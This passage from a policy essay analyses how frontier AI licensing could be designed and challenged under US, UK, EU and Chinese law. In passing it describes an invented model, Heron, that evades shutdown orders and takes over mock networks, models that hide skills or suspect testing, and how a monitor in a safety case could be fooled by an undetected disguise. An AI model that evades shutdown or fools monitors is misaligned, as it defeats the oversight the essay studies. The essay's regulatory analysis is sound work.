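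Nobody knows how much discretion an express clause would give an agency in practice. An article in the Yale Journal on Regulation examines the cases cited in that passage of *Loper Bright* and finds less guidance in them than lawyers had hoped. A judge would still have to interpret "substantially", for instance.

Even an agency with clear authority must explain its decisions, because courts set aside those that are "arbitrary and capricious". *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues) points out that experts have not agreed on technical standards, which could make AI licensing decisions hard to explain. In a 1983 case about nuclear waste, the Supreme Court told judges to defer most to an agency when it makes predictions at the frontiers of science. But in 1980 it had rejected a stricter workplace limit on benzene, a chemical that causes leukaemia, because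 the agency had not first found that the existing limit left a significant risk. Congress could avoid that problem for AI by making developers prove that a model is safe, as drug companies must for medicines. If the model counts as speech, however, the government may have to prove that it is dangerous.

### Is a model speech?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects speech, and programmers can communicate ideas in code. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, sued the State Department because he needed a licence to publish an encryption program called Snuffle. A federal district court held in 1996 that source code was speech, and a panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court agreed in 1999.

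The Ninth Circuit panel left open whether object code, the machine-run version of a program, which people can rarely read, is protected, though Mark and Scher interpret its opinion as denying that protection. The court withdrew the opinion when it agreed to rehear the case. Other appeals courts have since protected source code while letting the government regulate what the code does. In 2001 the Second Circuit, which covers New York, upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs.

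Mark and Scher expect courts to protect training algorithms, which engineers write, read and discuss, as speech, but not weights. Nobody reads a trillion weights to learn the author's ideas, and the weights work more like instructions to a machine. Courts seem more likely than not to rule this way, but the precedent is weak, and the DVD ruling suggests that code can be speech even though it directs a machine.

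A separate question, on which the Supreme Court has not ruled, is whether the First Amendment protects the text that a model produces. The Court has protected the right to receive foreign propaganda, and the law professor Eugene Volokh argues that AI users have a similar right as readers. Another law professor, Peter Salib, argues that AI output is not protected speech at all. Mark and Scher take a middle position, in which the First Amendment protects a person who uses a model to write but does not make the model a speaker. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's output was speech, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide.

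### When a licence is a prior restraint

Courts are much more hostile to prior restraint, which stops speech before it happens, than to punishment afterwards. In 1971 the government tried to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart looked for proof that publication would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" and found none. A ban on publishing AI research could have to meet the same standard. In 1979 a judge blocked a magazine article about how hydrogen bombs work, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material.

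Licensing is a milder restraint, and courts allow it with safeguards they developed in film censorship cases. Mark and Scher list clear standards, a prompt decision, access to a court, and a burden on the government to justify refusing a license.

Until the tests exist, who bears the burden of proof could decide many cases, but Mark and Scher may be asking more of the government than a court would. In a 1990 case about a city that licensed sex shops, the lead opinion did not put the burden of proof on the city, because an applicant with a business at stake has good reason to go to court. A large AI company has the same reason, but a researcher who wants to give a model away has no business at stake.

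Courts relax these demands when a law ignores the content of speech, though officials still need clear standards. The government must then show only that the law substantially serves an important interest. If the law targets content, the government must meet a much harder standard by showing a compelling interest and a narrowly drawn rule. Testing whether a model can break into a network measures what the model does, while testing whether it will explain how to grow a virus measures what it writes. Mark and Scher expect a licensing law to need both kinds of test. They think the government could successfully defend even the second kind, because in 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on teaching terrorist groups to resolve disputes peacefully, without requiring proof that the groups planned to attack the United States.

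The outcome may also depend on which activity needs the licence. A training licence is the easiest to defend, because the developer could still write and publish its algorithms, and a compute threshold applies whatever anyone's message is. Developers would still have some speech argument, since in 1983 the Court struck down a Minnesota tax on newspapers' paper and ink.

Refusing a licence for hosted access would affect what users can ask and read. But the regulator could often impose a narrower condition that is easier to justify, such as requiring the company to block only hacking tools or answers about dangerous viruses.

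Publishing weights is the hardest case. It is the activity most like publishing a book, and refusing a licence stops it completely. Conditions on use are a weak alternative to refusal, because anyone who has the weights can alter the model. But the government's argument about irreparable harm is also strongest here, because it cannot recall the copies. No court has decided whether requiring a licence to publish weights is a prior restraint.

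### Fair warning and a fair hearing

The Constitution forbids the government from taking life, liberty or property without "due process of law". Courts therefore treat a law as void for vagueness if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids, or if it lets officials enforce it as they please.

In *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Supreme Court upheld a village's licence requirement for shops selling items "designed or marketed for use" with illegal drugs. The Court tolerates more vagueness in business regulation, partly because a company can ask the regulator what a rule means. It tolerates less vagueness when the penalty is criminal or the law threatens speech, though requiring proof of intent can make a vague law easier to uphold.

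A3356, the New York Assembly bill, uses vague wording in its crimes as well as in its licensing standard. The bill would make it a felony to knowingly operate an AI system that inflicts "emotional harm" without a law enforcement or self-defence purpose. Operating a companion chatbot that upset its users might qualify. Another clause would make it a more serious felony, carrying up to 15 years in prison, to negligently let the code of a credit-scoring system spread beyond control. These clauses look more vulnerable to legal challenge than the licensing standard.

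Criminal penalties for risky training would have a further problem if the offence depended on what the finished model might have done. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Court struck down a law that lengthened sentences for people with earlier convictions for crimes posing a "serious potential risk" of injury. Judges had to imagine how someone would ordinarily commit the crime and then guess how dangerous that was. The Court did not object to judging the risk of a person's actual conduct. A prosecutor could point to a real training run, but the jury would also have to imagine a model that nobody had built.

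Due process also requires notice, a hearing and an impartial decision-maker before the government takes away something a person is entitled to. In *Bell v. Burson* (1971), Georgia had suspended an uninsured driver's licence after an accident without considering whether he was at fault. The Supreme Court held that he should first have had a hearing on that question. In an emergency, officials can act before a hearing. The Court allowed Chicago to do so in a 1908 case about the seizure of rotten food, and Mark and Scher expect courts to allow the same for an imminently dangerous model.

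How much procedure the government owes someone depends on the importance of what that person would lose, the risk of a mistake and the burden of further safeguards on the government. Poor tests raise the risk of a mistake, which strengthens a developer's case for a hearing with its own experts. A new applicant has a weaker claim than a licence holder, because it may not be entitled to anything yet. A statute that says "the Secretary shall issue a licence if the applicant meets these conditions" gives an applicant something to claim, but one that says "the Secretary may issue a licence" usually does not.

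### New York's character test

Under A3356, New York's secretary of state would apply a "character and general fitness" test that depends on the community's confidence and covers both the applicant and "any person associated with the applicant". The secretary would have no deadline for a decision. The secretary would have to explain why an upgrade was rejected, but after refusing a licence would only have to notify the applicant and return the licence fee.

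A court is unlikely to strike down the clause for delegating too much power. New York's highest court does enforce limits on delegation, and in 1987 it struck down a health council's smoking rules because the council had made choices that belonged to the legislature. But New York has long used a similar test for lawyers. The US Supreme Court upheld that test in 1971 by five votes to four, partly because long practice had narrowed it to dishonourable conduct relevant to the profession. AI developers have no such tradition to narrow the clause's wording, though the state could issue guidance. The clause would probably survive a vagueness challenge when applied to software that schedules surgery or guides lorries.

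It is much weaker if the licence controls speech. In *Shuttlesworth v. Birmingham* (1969), the Court threw out the conviction of a civil rights leader for marching without a permit. City officials could refuse permits on grounds that included "decency, good order, morals or convenience", which let them ban marches they disliked. "The confidence of the community" gives the secretary similar freedom. A secretary who disliked a chatbot's political answers could question its maker's ethics, and a court would have little to check the decision against.

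An applicant refused a licence without reasons or a chance to reply could also bring a due process challenge. The bill lets applicants appeal to the department, and New York's courts can overturn arbitrary decisions. It would help more if the bill listed the facts that count against an applicant, such as fraud convictions, lies to regulators or earlier breaches of a licence, and required a decision with written reasons by a fixed date.

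### Britain and the European Union

British courts cannot strike down an act of Parliament for delegating too much, so Lord Holmes's AI bill would be valid even though it leaves nearly everything to a minister. But they can quash regulations that go beyond the minister's powers. In *Ahmed v HM Treasury* (2010), the Treasury had frozen the assets of people it suspected of terrorism, using a power to make "necessary or expedient" orders. The UK Supreme Court quashed the order because such general words did not authorise such a serious interference with basic rights. As with the major questions doctrine, a minister who wanted to stop people from publishing models would be safer with a power that explicitly covered publication.

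The European Convention on Human Rights, which applies in Britain through the Human Rights Act 1998, requires criminal offences and restrictions on expression to be clear enough for people to foresee the consequences of their actions, with legal advice if necessary. A large AI company can afford that advice, which makes a word such as "material" easier to defend. If an act of Parliament breaches the convention, a British court can declare it incompatible, but the act stays in force until Parliament or ministers change it.

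EU law limits delegation more strictly than American or British law does in practice. Under Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, legislation must contain the "essential elements", and the Commission may supplement or amend only the rest. In 2012 the EU's Court of Justice annulled rules on sea patrols that the Council had adopted under a delegated power. The rules let border guards stop ships and send back the people on board, and the court held that the legislature had to make such political choices, which affected fundamental rights.

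The AI Act expressly allows the Commission to raise the 10^25 FLOP threshold. The Commission almost certainly could not use that power to require a licence for models above the threshold, because whether developers need permission is an essential element of the law, which the legislature must decide itself. It also could not leave the decision to a standards organisation, because the 1958 *Meroni* ruling bars EU institutions from giving private bodies wide discretion.

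## How a licence to train or deploy is granted

A company that wants a licence usually files an application with supporting evidence. Officials check that the application is complete, study it, ask questions and then decide. A company that is refused can appeal. When the tests are poor, the result often depends on who has to prove what and what happens if officials don't decide in time.

### Who has to prove what

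When experts disagree about whether a model is safe enough, as they did about the invented model Heron, the licensing decision depends on who has the burden of proof. If the developer has to prove that Heron is safe enough, the regulator must refuse the licence, but if the regulator has to prove that it is not, the regulator must grant the licence.

Most licensing laws put the burden of proof on the applicant, who knows the product best and can pay for the tests. This also gives developers a reason to improve the tests, because a company without evidence can't sell its product. If the regulator has the burden of proof, developers benefit from the lack of tests.

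The law should also specify how sure the regulator must be that a model is safe before approving it. Under the ordinary civil standard of "more likely than not", an official who saw a 40% chance that Heron would cause a disaster would have to approve it. But requiring near-certainty would rule out every frontier model, since nobody can prove that a model lacks an ability. A legislature could reasonably require more confidence when the risk is a mass-casualty attack than when it is ordinary fraud.

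### When the regulator does not answer

From 1938, American law let a company sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the Food and Drug Administration objected. Lawyers call this deemed approval. In September 1960 the William S. Merrell Company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the official in charge, kept replying that the application was incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time. In November 1961 German doctors linked the drug to severe birth defects, and Merrell withdrew its application the following March. Congress then abolished deemed approval for new drugs.

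Kelsey had no test showing that thalidomide harmed unborn children. She thought the company's evidence was weak, and she could act on that judgment only because she controlled when the review period began. An official with less nerve, or a longer queue of applications, would probably have allowed the drug onto the market.

Deemed approval, which grants a licence if the regulator doesn't answer in time, protects companies from slow officials, but it lets unexamined models through when the regulator is most overloaded. If an explicit answer is required, an understaffed office can hold up an industry without deciding anything. New York's A3356 uses deemed approval for upgrades but requires an explicit answer for a first licence, with no deadline.

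A government can also penalise delay by limiting the regulator's fees. In 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to decide applications for new reactors within 18 months, and to enforce the deadline by capping the fees it charges applicants. A late decision then costs the regulator money but doesn't allow anyone to run an unexamined reactor. The same penalty could work for an AI regulator if it depended on fees.

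### Permits for each stage

ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* proposes three kinds of licence. A developer would need a training licence for any model above 10^25 FLOP, and would submit a plan for reducing risks and shutting the system down to get one. Cloud companies and data centres that could perform more than 10^17 operations per second would need a compute licence. Companies building applications on a licensed model would need an application licence, with automatic approval unless the application significantly increased the model's capabilities.

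The compute licence would cover surprisingly small operators. About 100 H100 chips can reach 10^17 operations per second, and at half that speed they would need more than six years to train a model at the threshold of 10^25 operations. Licensing such operators might still make sense as a way to track chips that someone could later combine. The proposal is only a few pages long and does not specify deadlines, the burden of proof or the right to appeal.

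The Center for AI Policy's 2024 model bill is much more detailed. thezvi (2024), in *RTFB*, a blogger's clause-by-clause commentary, describes four tiers of concern:

| Tier | Starting definition | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Less than 10^24 FLOP in the final training run | Nothing |
| Medium | At least 10^24 FLOP, unless a higher tier applies | Register the training plan and test the model every month |
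| High | Has an ability that could pose major security risks, or is at or near the frontier | Get permits for hardware, training, holding the weights and deployment |
| Extremely high | The agency must define it within 12 months | Meet deployment rules that the agency must write within 30 months |

If a medium-concern model scores 80% on any specified benchmark, the developer must stop training and report it, because the model now counts as high-concern. This is a sensible use of an imperfect test, since the score triggers a closer look and does not decide whether the model is safe. But the agency would have to keep replacing the benchmarks, because scores on tests such as SWE-bench have risen so fast that ordinary models would soon reach a fixed 80% threshold.

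The bill also handles well the problem of licensing a model that does not exist yet. Applicants for a training permit would describe the maximum capabilities they intend, explain why these are safe and give a theory of how they will develop. They would also plan what to do if the forecast turned out wrong, which might include halting the run. Heron's developer might predict that the finished model would take over nine mock networks, and promise to stop training if an unfinished version took over 12. The regulator could then see that the developer no longer understood its own model, even without knowing how dangerous a model that can take over 12 networks is.

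Three randomly chosen officials, whom the bill calls "AI Judges", would score each application with help from private technical evaluators, normally within 60 days. Besides the technical plans, they would consider the applicant's insurance, its record of forecasting capabilities, and its resources and reputation. The bill sets no pass mark and leaves the scoring rules to the agency. The applicant could appeal to a fixed board, which could consider the case afresh, and then to the courts.

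As thezvi objects, a company could spend a fortune preparing without knowing what would decide its application, and officials could favour companies they liked. But he thinks determined companies would get around any purely technical list of requirements. His preference for more hard requirements and fewer points seems right for things an inspector can already check, such as insurance, a compute budget and protection against theft. Officials will need discretion for longer when judging a model's capabilities.

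The bill also sets its penalties the wrong way round. Training after a refusal would be a felony, but using or improving a frontier model without ever applying would be only a misdemeanour, so a developer that expected a refusal might be better off not applying. A later version of the bill, the Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* (2025), bases permits on independent private audits.

### Who has to act first

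The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, U.S. Senate bill S. 5616, proposed something resembling a deployment licence. Republican Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues introduced it in December 2024, and it lapsed two weeks later when that Congress ended. An Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department would have had a year to design a test for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have run the test themselves and sent in the results. The office could then have reviewed the model for up to 90 days and prohibited its deployment if the remaining risks to national security were too great.

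But section 9 bans only the deployment of a model that the office has already prohibited. A developer could have submitted its results and released the model the next day, unless the Commerce Secretary had used a separate power to set timelines. The office did not have to open a review. A prohibition on day 90 would still have stopped most of the harm if the developer ran the model on its own computers, but it would have come far too late if the developer had published the weights on day two.

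The test would have measured how much a model added to "baseline risk", meaning what a person could do towards a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber threat without a covered model. That person could still have used a smaller model, so the baseline would have risen as small models improved. Heron might have failed the test one year because of its advice on viruses and passed the next without having changed. The office also could not have required tests for any other kind of risk, so Heron's evasion of shutdown orders would not have counted against it.

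Reuters reported on 11 September 2026 that Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were discussing a government power to block unsafe models, with companies able to challenge a block in federal court. They had not agreed how far the power would go, and the talks had stalled by the end of the month, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, proposed instead to give the government 45 days' access to a model before release. He asked the Senate to pass his bill by unanimous consent on 29 September, but Cruz objected (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Warner had told Reuters that too much of the Cruz-Klobuchar bill dealt with reporting incidents after they happened (*'I'm not a doomer'*).

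A bill that Senator Mark Warner published in July would have given the National Security Agency (NSA) at least 21 days with a model. According to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), the developer would have to hand over the weights and the software needed to run them, but it could ignore the agency's advice and release the model even if the testing was unfinished. The law firm calls this "a mandatory checkpoint without a formal licensing regime". The bill covers any model that performs well at seriously dangerous tasks or "could be modified" to do so (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026). A developer would therefore need capability tests to find out whether it had to give the NSA its model for testing, though a new federal board would develop those tests.

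Access is useful only if it lasts long enough to complete the tests. Active Site's laboratory trial with beginners took eight weeks (56 days), which is longer than 45 days and would take up nearly all of the Center for AI Policy's 60 days. Heron's simulated business ran for 90 days.

| Design | What the developer must do before release | If officials do nothing | Who must go to court over a block |
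|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill | Get a permit | The developer waits | The developer |
| S. 5616 | Test the model and report the results | The developer may release | The developer, after an appeal to the Secretary |
| Senate talks, September 2026 | Not settled | Not settled | The developer |
| Warner's July bill | Give the NSA 21 days' access | The developer may release after 21 days | Nobody, as there is no power to block |
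| Anthropic's draft | Test the model and publish a safety plan | The developer may release | The government |

Whether approval must come before release matters most when the evidence is unclear, as it usually will be until the tests improve. A model that needs a licence stays off the market while its safety is in doubt, but officials who only have a power to block must let it out unless they can find the danger, using evidence that the developer mostly holds.

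Anthropic's draft bill sets the strictest requirements for officials, who would need a judge's order to halt an AI even after finding an imminent danger. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*, the danger would also have to come from cyberattacks, biological weapons or a model escaping its developer's control. Heron's results do not come close to proving a danger on the scale the draft requires.

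There is a good argument for involving a judge. A government that could stop any model by citing national security might use the power against a company whose chatbot it disliked. Officials who must approve every release also tend to be too cautious, because the public blames them for disasters but rarely notices the benefits lost when they delay a product.

American merger law offers a compromise. Companies planning a large merger must notify the government and then normally wait 30 days, a period officials can extend by asking for more information. If officials object, they must persuade a judge to stop the deal. A similar law for AI could make developers wait but require the government to justify a longer ban. This would protect against slow officials and political abuse better than a licence, but it would work badly if the government had no test good enough to convince a judge.

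### What an imperfect test does

Suppose developers apply for licences for 1,000 models, ten of which are dangerous. A test fails 80% of the dangerous models but also 10% of the safe ones. A regulator that follows the test would refuse to license 107 models, eight dangerous and 99 safe, and would license the other 893, two of which are dangerous.

Now suppose that 100 of the 1,000 are dangerous and the test stays the same:

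| | 10 dangerous models | 100 dangerous models |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models refused | 8 | 80 |
| Safe models refused | 99 | 90 |
| Share of refused models that are dangerous | 7% | 47% |
| Dangerous models licensed | 2 | 20 |

The second regulator's refusals are far easier to defend because nearly half of them are right, but it also licenses ten times as many dangerous models as the first. As models become more capable, a regulator's refusals could become easier to defend in court while its approvals become more dangerous. The rule for who needs a licence matters for the same reason, since exempting obviously harmless models raises the share of refusals that are correct.

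In the first case, the regulator holds back about 12 safe models for each dangerous one it catches. If all safe models are equally valuable, this is worthwhile only if releasing a dangerous model does more than 12 times as much harm as refusing a safe one. Releasing a model that could help start a pandemic clearly would, but releasing one that writes convincing spam might not.

If all 107 refused models appealed and took a second, independent test of the same quality, about 89 safe models would get their licences, but so would one or two of the eight dangerous ones. That is a real gain for developers, but it also supports thezvi's complaint that the Center for AI Policy's bill gives companies several chances to overturn a refusal, even though a wrongful approval is the worse mistake. Giving some of the approved models a second test would help catch wrongful approvals.

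Nobody would know the 80% figure precisely. To measure it, researchers need models they already know are dangerous, perhaps ones they have trained to hide a skill. If a test caught eight out of ten such models, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 44% to 97%. The rate could also be lower for models that became dangerous in a way the researchers hadn't thought of.

### Safety cases

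A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, with evidence for each step. Britain has required one for every offshore oil platform since the early 1990s, after the explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. ControlAI's licensing proposal would ban developing or deploying an AI system without a safety case.

A safety case can substitute for a missing test by making the test's result less important. Nobody knows for certain whether Heron could take over a real power company's network, but its developer could assume that it can and argue that customers would not be able to use it that way. Heron would run only on well-guarded computers, staff would check who the customers were, and a second program would monitor requests and close an account at the first sign of an attack. An inspector can check these safeguards without knowing the limits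 of what Heron can do.

The argument can even include numbers. If the monitor recognises just 5% of harmful requests and an attack needs 100 of them, the chance that the attacker finishes unnoticed is:

0.95^100 ≈ 0.6%

This assumes that the monitor has a fresh chance to catch each request. An attacker who found a disguise that the monitor never recognised could use it 100 times and succeed every time. The developer would not know about the disguise, because otherwise it would have fixed the monitor. A regulator that relied on the same research and the developer's own data probably wouldn't know either, so it would find no mistake in the argument and approve the model.

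People reviewing a system's safety can miss problems even when the facts are available. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the manufacturer had left more than 40% of the listed hazards open, and that the defence ministry and its independent adviser had failed to catch this. They had all assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway because of its long record. A new kind of AI model has no long record, but developers and regulators who come from the same few companies could easily share other assumptions.

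ControlAI's proposal asks for a safety case that explains why the AI "won't use the capabilities of concern", which is a particularly difficult kind to make. It is easier for a developer to show that its computers are locked than to show how a model will behave, especially one that often suspects it is being tested. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) also quotes Nat Purser, who works for a group that supports compulsory audits, as saying that it is getting harder to understand why models act as they do.

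A regulator could reduce the danger by paying an independent team to attack each safety case and by limiting the first release to a few customers. It could also require the developer to state in advance what evidence would prove the argument wrong. For Heron, that might be a single attack that outsiders noticed before the monitor did. These steps could not be relied on to reveal a danger that nobody had imagined, but they would give the regulator a better chance of finding one before the model reached millions of people.

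### Nuclear reactors

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses reactors under a standard as open-ended as any in the AI bills. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 requires it to find that a reactor will provide "adequate protection" to public health and safety, but does not define the phrase. Courts have largely left the definition to the commission, although a federal appeals court ruled in 1987 that the commission may not consider costs when deciding what protection is adequate.

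The applicant has to prove its case. In January 2022 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused Oklo's application for a small reactor of a new design because the company had not supplied enough information about possible accidents and safety systems. The commission did not find that the reactor was dangerous, and Oklo was free to apply again. An AI regulator with the same power could refuse to license a model it did not understand, even if it had not proved that the model was harmful.

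Over decades, the NRC filled in its open standard with detailed rules, which mostly suited large reactors cooled by ordinary water. One rule limits the temperature of the metal tubes around the fuel to 2,200°F during certain accidents, but some newer reactors keep their fuel in molten salt and have no such tubes. Orrick's *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026) reports that Congress told the commission in 2019 to write rules that would work for many technologies. Those rules, known as Part 53, took effect on 29 April 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors and proposes streamlined path* (2026).

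*NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (Morgan Lewis, 2026) describes Part 53 as optional and less prescriptive than the older rules. Designers can use risk analysis to decide which safety measures they need, and officials expect reviews to take 18 months or less, according to Nuclear Engineering International (2026). This is encouraging for AI because it shows that a regulator can judge a design by its results without prescribing how to build it. However, the method works partly because radiation doses are measured in the same units for every reactor. AI has no common unit for the risks of hacking, biological weapons and loss of control. Even with a common unit, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission took seven years to finish the rules.

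The NRC's older two-step procedure, with one permit to build a reactor and a separate licence to run it, closely resembles separate training and deployment licences. In 1956 the agency's predecessor permitted construction of Fermi 1, an experimental reactor near Detroit, although an expert committee had advised that there was too little information to be sure it was safe. Labour unions sued, and in 1961 the Supreme Court ruled that the agency could leave the final safety decision until the reactor was ready to operate. Justice William Douglas dissented, warning that once a company had spent millions, the momentum would be on its side.

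In 1966, after Fermi 1 had received its operating licence, part of its fuel melted when a loose piece of metal blocked the coolant. The metal came from a plate that engineers had added for safety late in construction. Nobody was hurt. The two-step method is riskier for AI, because a reactor can't melt down before it is fuelled, but thieves can steal a trained model, and its developer can use it internally, before it has a deployment licence.

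Under a rule from October 2026, the commission also lets applicants reuse test data from demonstration reactors that the energy and defence departments have authorised. Applicants must still meet every normal requirement, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*, though critics worry about classified data and about departments that accept different levels of risk. AI developers could similarly submit results from an earlier model or a small trial. This evidence would be weaker, because a commercial reactor can follow its prototype's design closely, while a larger AI model may gain abilities that its predecessor lacked.

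Unfamiliar reactor designs still take the longest. New NRC rules allow 18 months for the most complex contested hearings and six for the simplest, and a design that has never been licensed leaves more to resolve, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC sets six-month limit for some contested hearings* (2026). For an AI regulator, almost every frontier model would be a new design. If METR's trend continued, models' time horizons would grow 32-fold in 18 months, so the regulator might finish studying a model long after its developer had replaced it.

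An open standard also needs experienced people to apply it. The NRC has been losing them, and FedScoop quotes Commissioner Bradley Crowell as saying that "interns and fellows" will replace the agency's most senior staff. A new AI regulator would start with no senior staff of its own.

### China's question banks

China approves unfamiliar models much faster because its review is narrower. A company sends its security assessment to the local office of the national internet regulator, where officials often question the model themselves before passing the file to the national office. The 2023 rules set no deadline for the decision. Baidu unveiled its chatbot Ernie in March 2023 and let selected users try it, then opened it to everyone at the end of August, after officials had approved it. By the end of March 2025, 346 services had completed the process.

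The current national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025 and tells companies how to test themselves. A company must build a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk, including subversion, discrimination and breaches of privacy. It also needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer, so that a company can't pass by making a model refuse everything. The main pass marks are:

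| Test | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to the main question bank | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | No more than 5% refused |

The same questions work for any chatbot, whatever its design or training method. A small company with an unusual model can find out what the regulator expects and test for it before applying, which a developer could not do under most of the American bills. But the company writes its own question bank, and officials can demand more than the standard requires.

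The pass marks are also too low for catastrophic risks. If a model refuses 95% of forbidden requests and each attempt is independent, someone who asks a question in 20 different ways has a 64% chance of getting an answer. That may be tolerable when the answer insults a national hero, but one good answer about making a virus more contagious could be enough to cause a catastrophe.

If a regulator added questions about viruses and raised the pass mark to 99.9%, it would learn how reliably the model refused to help, but not how much help the model could give. Reliable refusals might be enough for a hosted model. But anyone who downloads an open-weights model can train it to stop refusing, and the regulator could learn very little from a high score about what the model could do after that.

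## Exemptions for licensed code, training processes and contexts

A licence covers what the regulator examined, but developers keep changing their models after licensing by fixing faults, retraining on new data and connecting the models to other software. A licensing law has to define what a licence covers precisely enough for developers to tell when a changed model needs a new licence.

Most licensing laws forbid a broad class of activity and then exempt whatever the regulator has licensed. Section 511 of New York's A3356, for example, forbids anyone to operate a high-risk AI system without a licence. This approach suits a field with poor tests because the legislature can pass a broad ban without first working out which systems are safe. Activities the drafters did not foresee stay illegal until the regulator has reviewed them. But a loosely worded exemption can permit most of what the law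 bans, so the exemption needs more careful drafting than the ban.

An exemption can cover a fixed version of a model, a training process that may produce many versions, or a context of use, such as a sealed laboratory.

### A fixed version

A regulator can identify a model's weights by their hash, a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file. Changing even one weight gives a different hash, so an inspector can quickly check that a company is running the model the regulator tested.

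A hash identifies a file but doesn't show how the model behaves, which is what the regulator cares about. Developers often store weights less precisely to make a model cheaper to run, which changes nearly every number in the file but usually has little effect on the answers. A company can also change the model's behaviour a great deal without changing the weights, by rewriting the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation or by giving it a web browser.

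A version's performance can change as the conditions of its use change, even if nobody modifies it. *AEGIS* reports that by June 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised more than 1,500 medical devices that use machine learning, and that makers generally lock them after authorisation. Their accuracy can decline as patients and equipment change, and the FDA's database of adverse events misses this because a gradual decline is not a reportable event. With a frontier model, the regulator would worry more about the model becoming more capable. The invented model Heron, for instance, took over more mock networks after specialists improved its tools, even though its weights stayed the same.

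### New York's four kinds of change

Section 519 of the New York State Assembly bill sorts changes to a licensed system's source code, the instructions that programmers write, into four kinds:

| Kind of change | Definition | What the licensee must do |
|---|---|---|
| Update | A minor improvement, error correction, cosmetic change or other change intended to improve functionality, compatibility, security or performance | Nothing under section 519 |
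| Modification | Alters the way the system makes decisions | Get written consent, or wait out the state's deadline |
| Upgrade | Adds new features or functions | The same |
| Rewrite | Effectively creates a new version, or nullifies much of what the state found when it granted the licence | Go through a review like that for a new application |

The scheme is reasonable for ordinary software. If a hospital's scheduling program shows the wrong date, correcting it is an update. Changing how the program ranks patients is a modification, and adding text-message reminders is an upgrade. Replacing the whole ranking program would be a rewrite, which the state would have 180 business days to review, plus an extension of up to 180 days. With the full extension, the review could take more than 14 months, long enough for METR's time horizon to double about four times.

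The categories overlap, since a new way of ranking patients could also count as an update. Section 510 adds to the confusion by requiring developers to disclose high-risk systems, and "any updates", by applying for a licence. Read literally, it would require a company that corrected a spelling mistake to apply for a licence, even though section 519 requires no consent for the correction. A court would probably avoid that result, but the legislature could easily fix the wording.

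Trained weights are a more serious problem because programmers write the code that trains a model, not the weights themselves. Fine-tuning can alter every weight without changing the source code, so section 519, read literally, would not apply to it. A court could read "source code" broadly enough to include weights, but then almost any fine-tuning would be a modification, because it alters how the model makes decisions. It would usually be an update too, because developers fine-tune models to improve them.

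The definition of an upgrade also assumes that the licensee knows what it has added. A programmer who writes a reminder feature does know, but training can give a model an ability that nobody intended or has noticed yet. The licensee cannot describe that ability in its notice to the state or assess its risks.

The definition of a rewrite is more useful, because part of it depends on whether the state's original findings still hold. That question applies equally well to code, weights and tools. An invented clause could build on it:

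> Before deploying any change to a model's weights, standing instructions, tools or permitted running time, the licensee shall repeat the tests on which the licence relies. If a result falls outside the range stated in the licence, the licensee shall not deploy the change without the regulator's written consent.

This clause would be only as reliable as the tests. Running them for every small correction would be expensive, so the regulator could exempt corrections that leave the weights, instructions and tools unchanged. A3356 already contains some of the provisions needed to check compliance. It requires operators to keep a backup of every version of a system, and the secretary of state to review systems periodically, taking into account how often they change.

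Under Section 523, another company's software needs only a certificate of compliance if it helps a licensed system to work or adds services to it. Software that uses the licensed system to gain new high-risk abilities needs its own licence. A company that supplied Heron with a calendar would therefore need a certificate, while one that used Heron to steer its delivery vans would need a licence.

The state checks only that the outside system meets cybersecurity standards before issuing the certificate. Under the section, no system can be required to have more than one certificate. If the calendar's maker later added a way to make payments, it might not have to apply again, even though the change would let Heron spend money.

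### Approved retraining

Since December 2022, American law has let makers of medical devices get some changes approved in advance. The maker submits a predetermined change control plan with its application. Once the FDA has authorised the device and the plan, the maker can make the planned changes without applying again. The agency can therefore approve a method for retraining an AI device's model before the retrained model exists.

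The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) asks for a plan in three parts. The maker first lists a limited number of specific changes. The maker then describes how it will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release it, including the scores the new version must reach. Finally, it assesses the benefits and risks. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, report that the agency's final version of the guidance, issued in August 2025, includes a flowchart for deciding when a change still needs a new submission.

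If a retrained version passes the tests, the maker records the change and releases it. If the maker departs from the plan, the device generally becomes "adulterated and misbranded", and the FDA can seize it or ask a court to stop its sale. The guidance is not binding, but the statute bans selling such devices.

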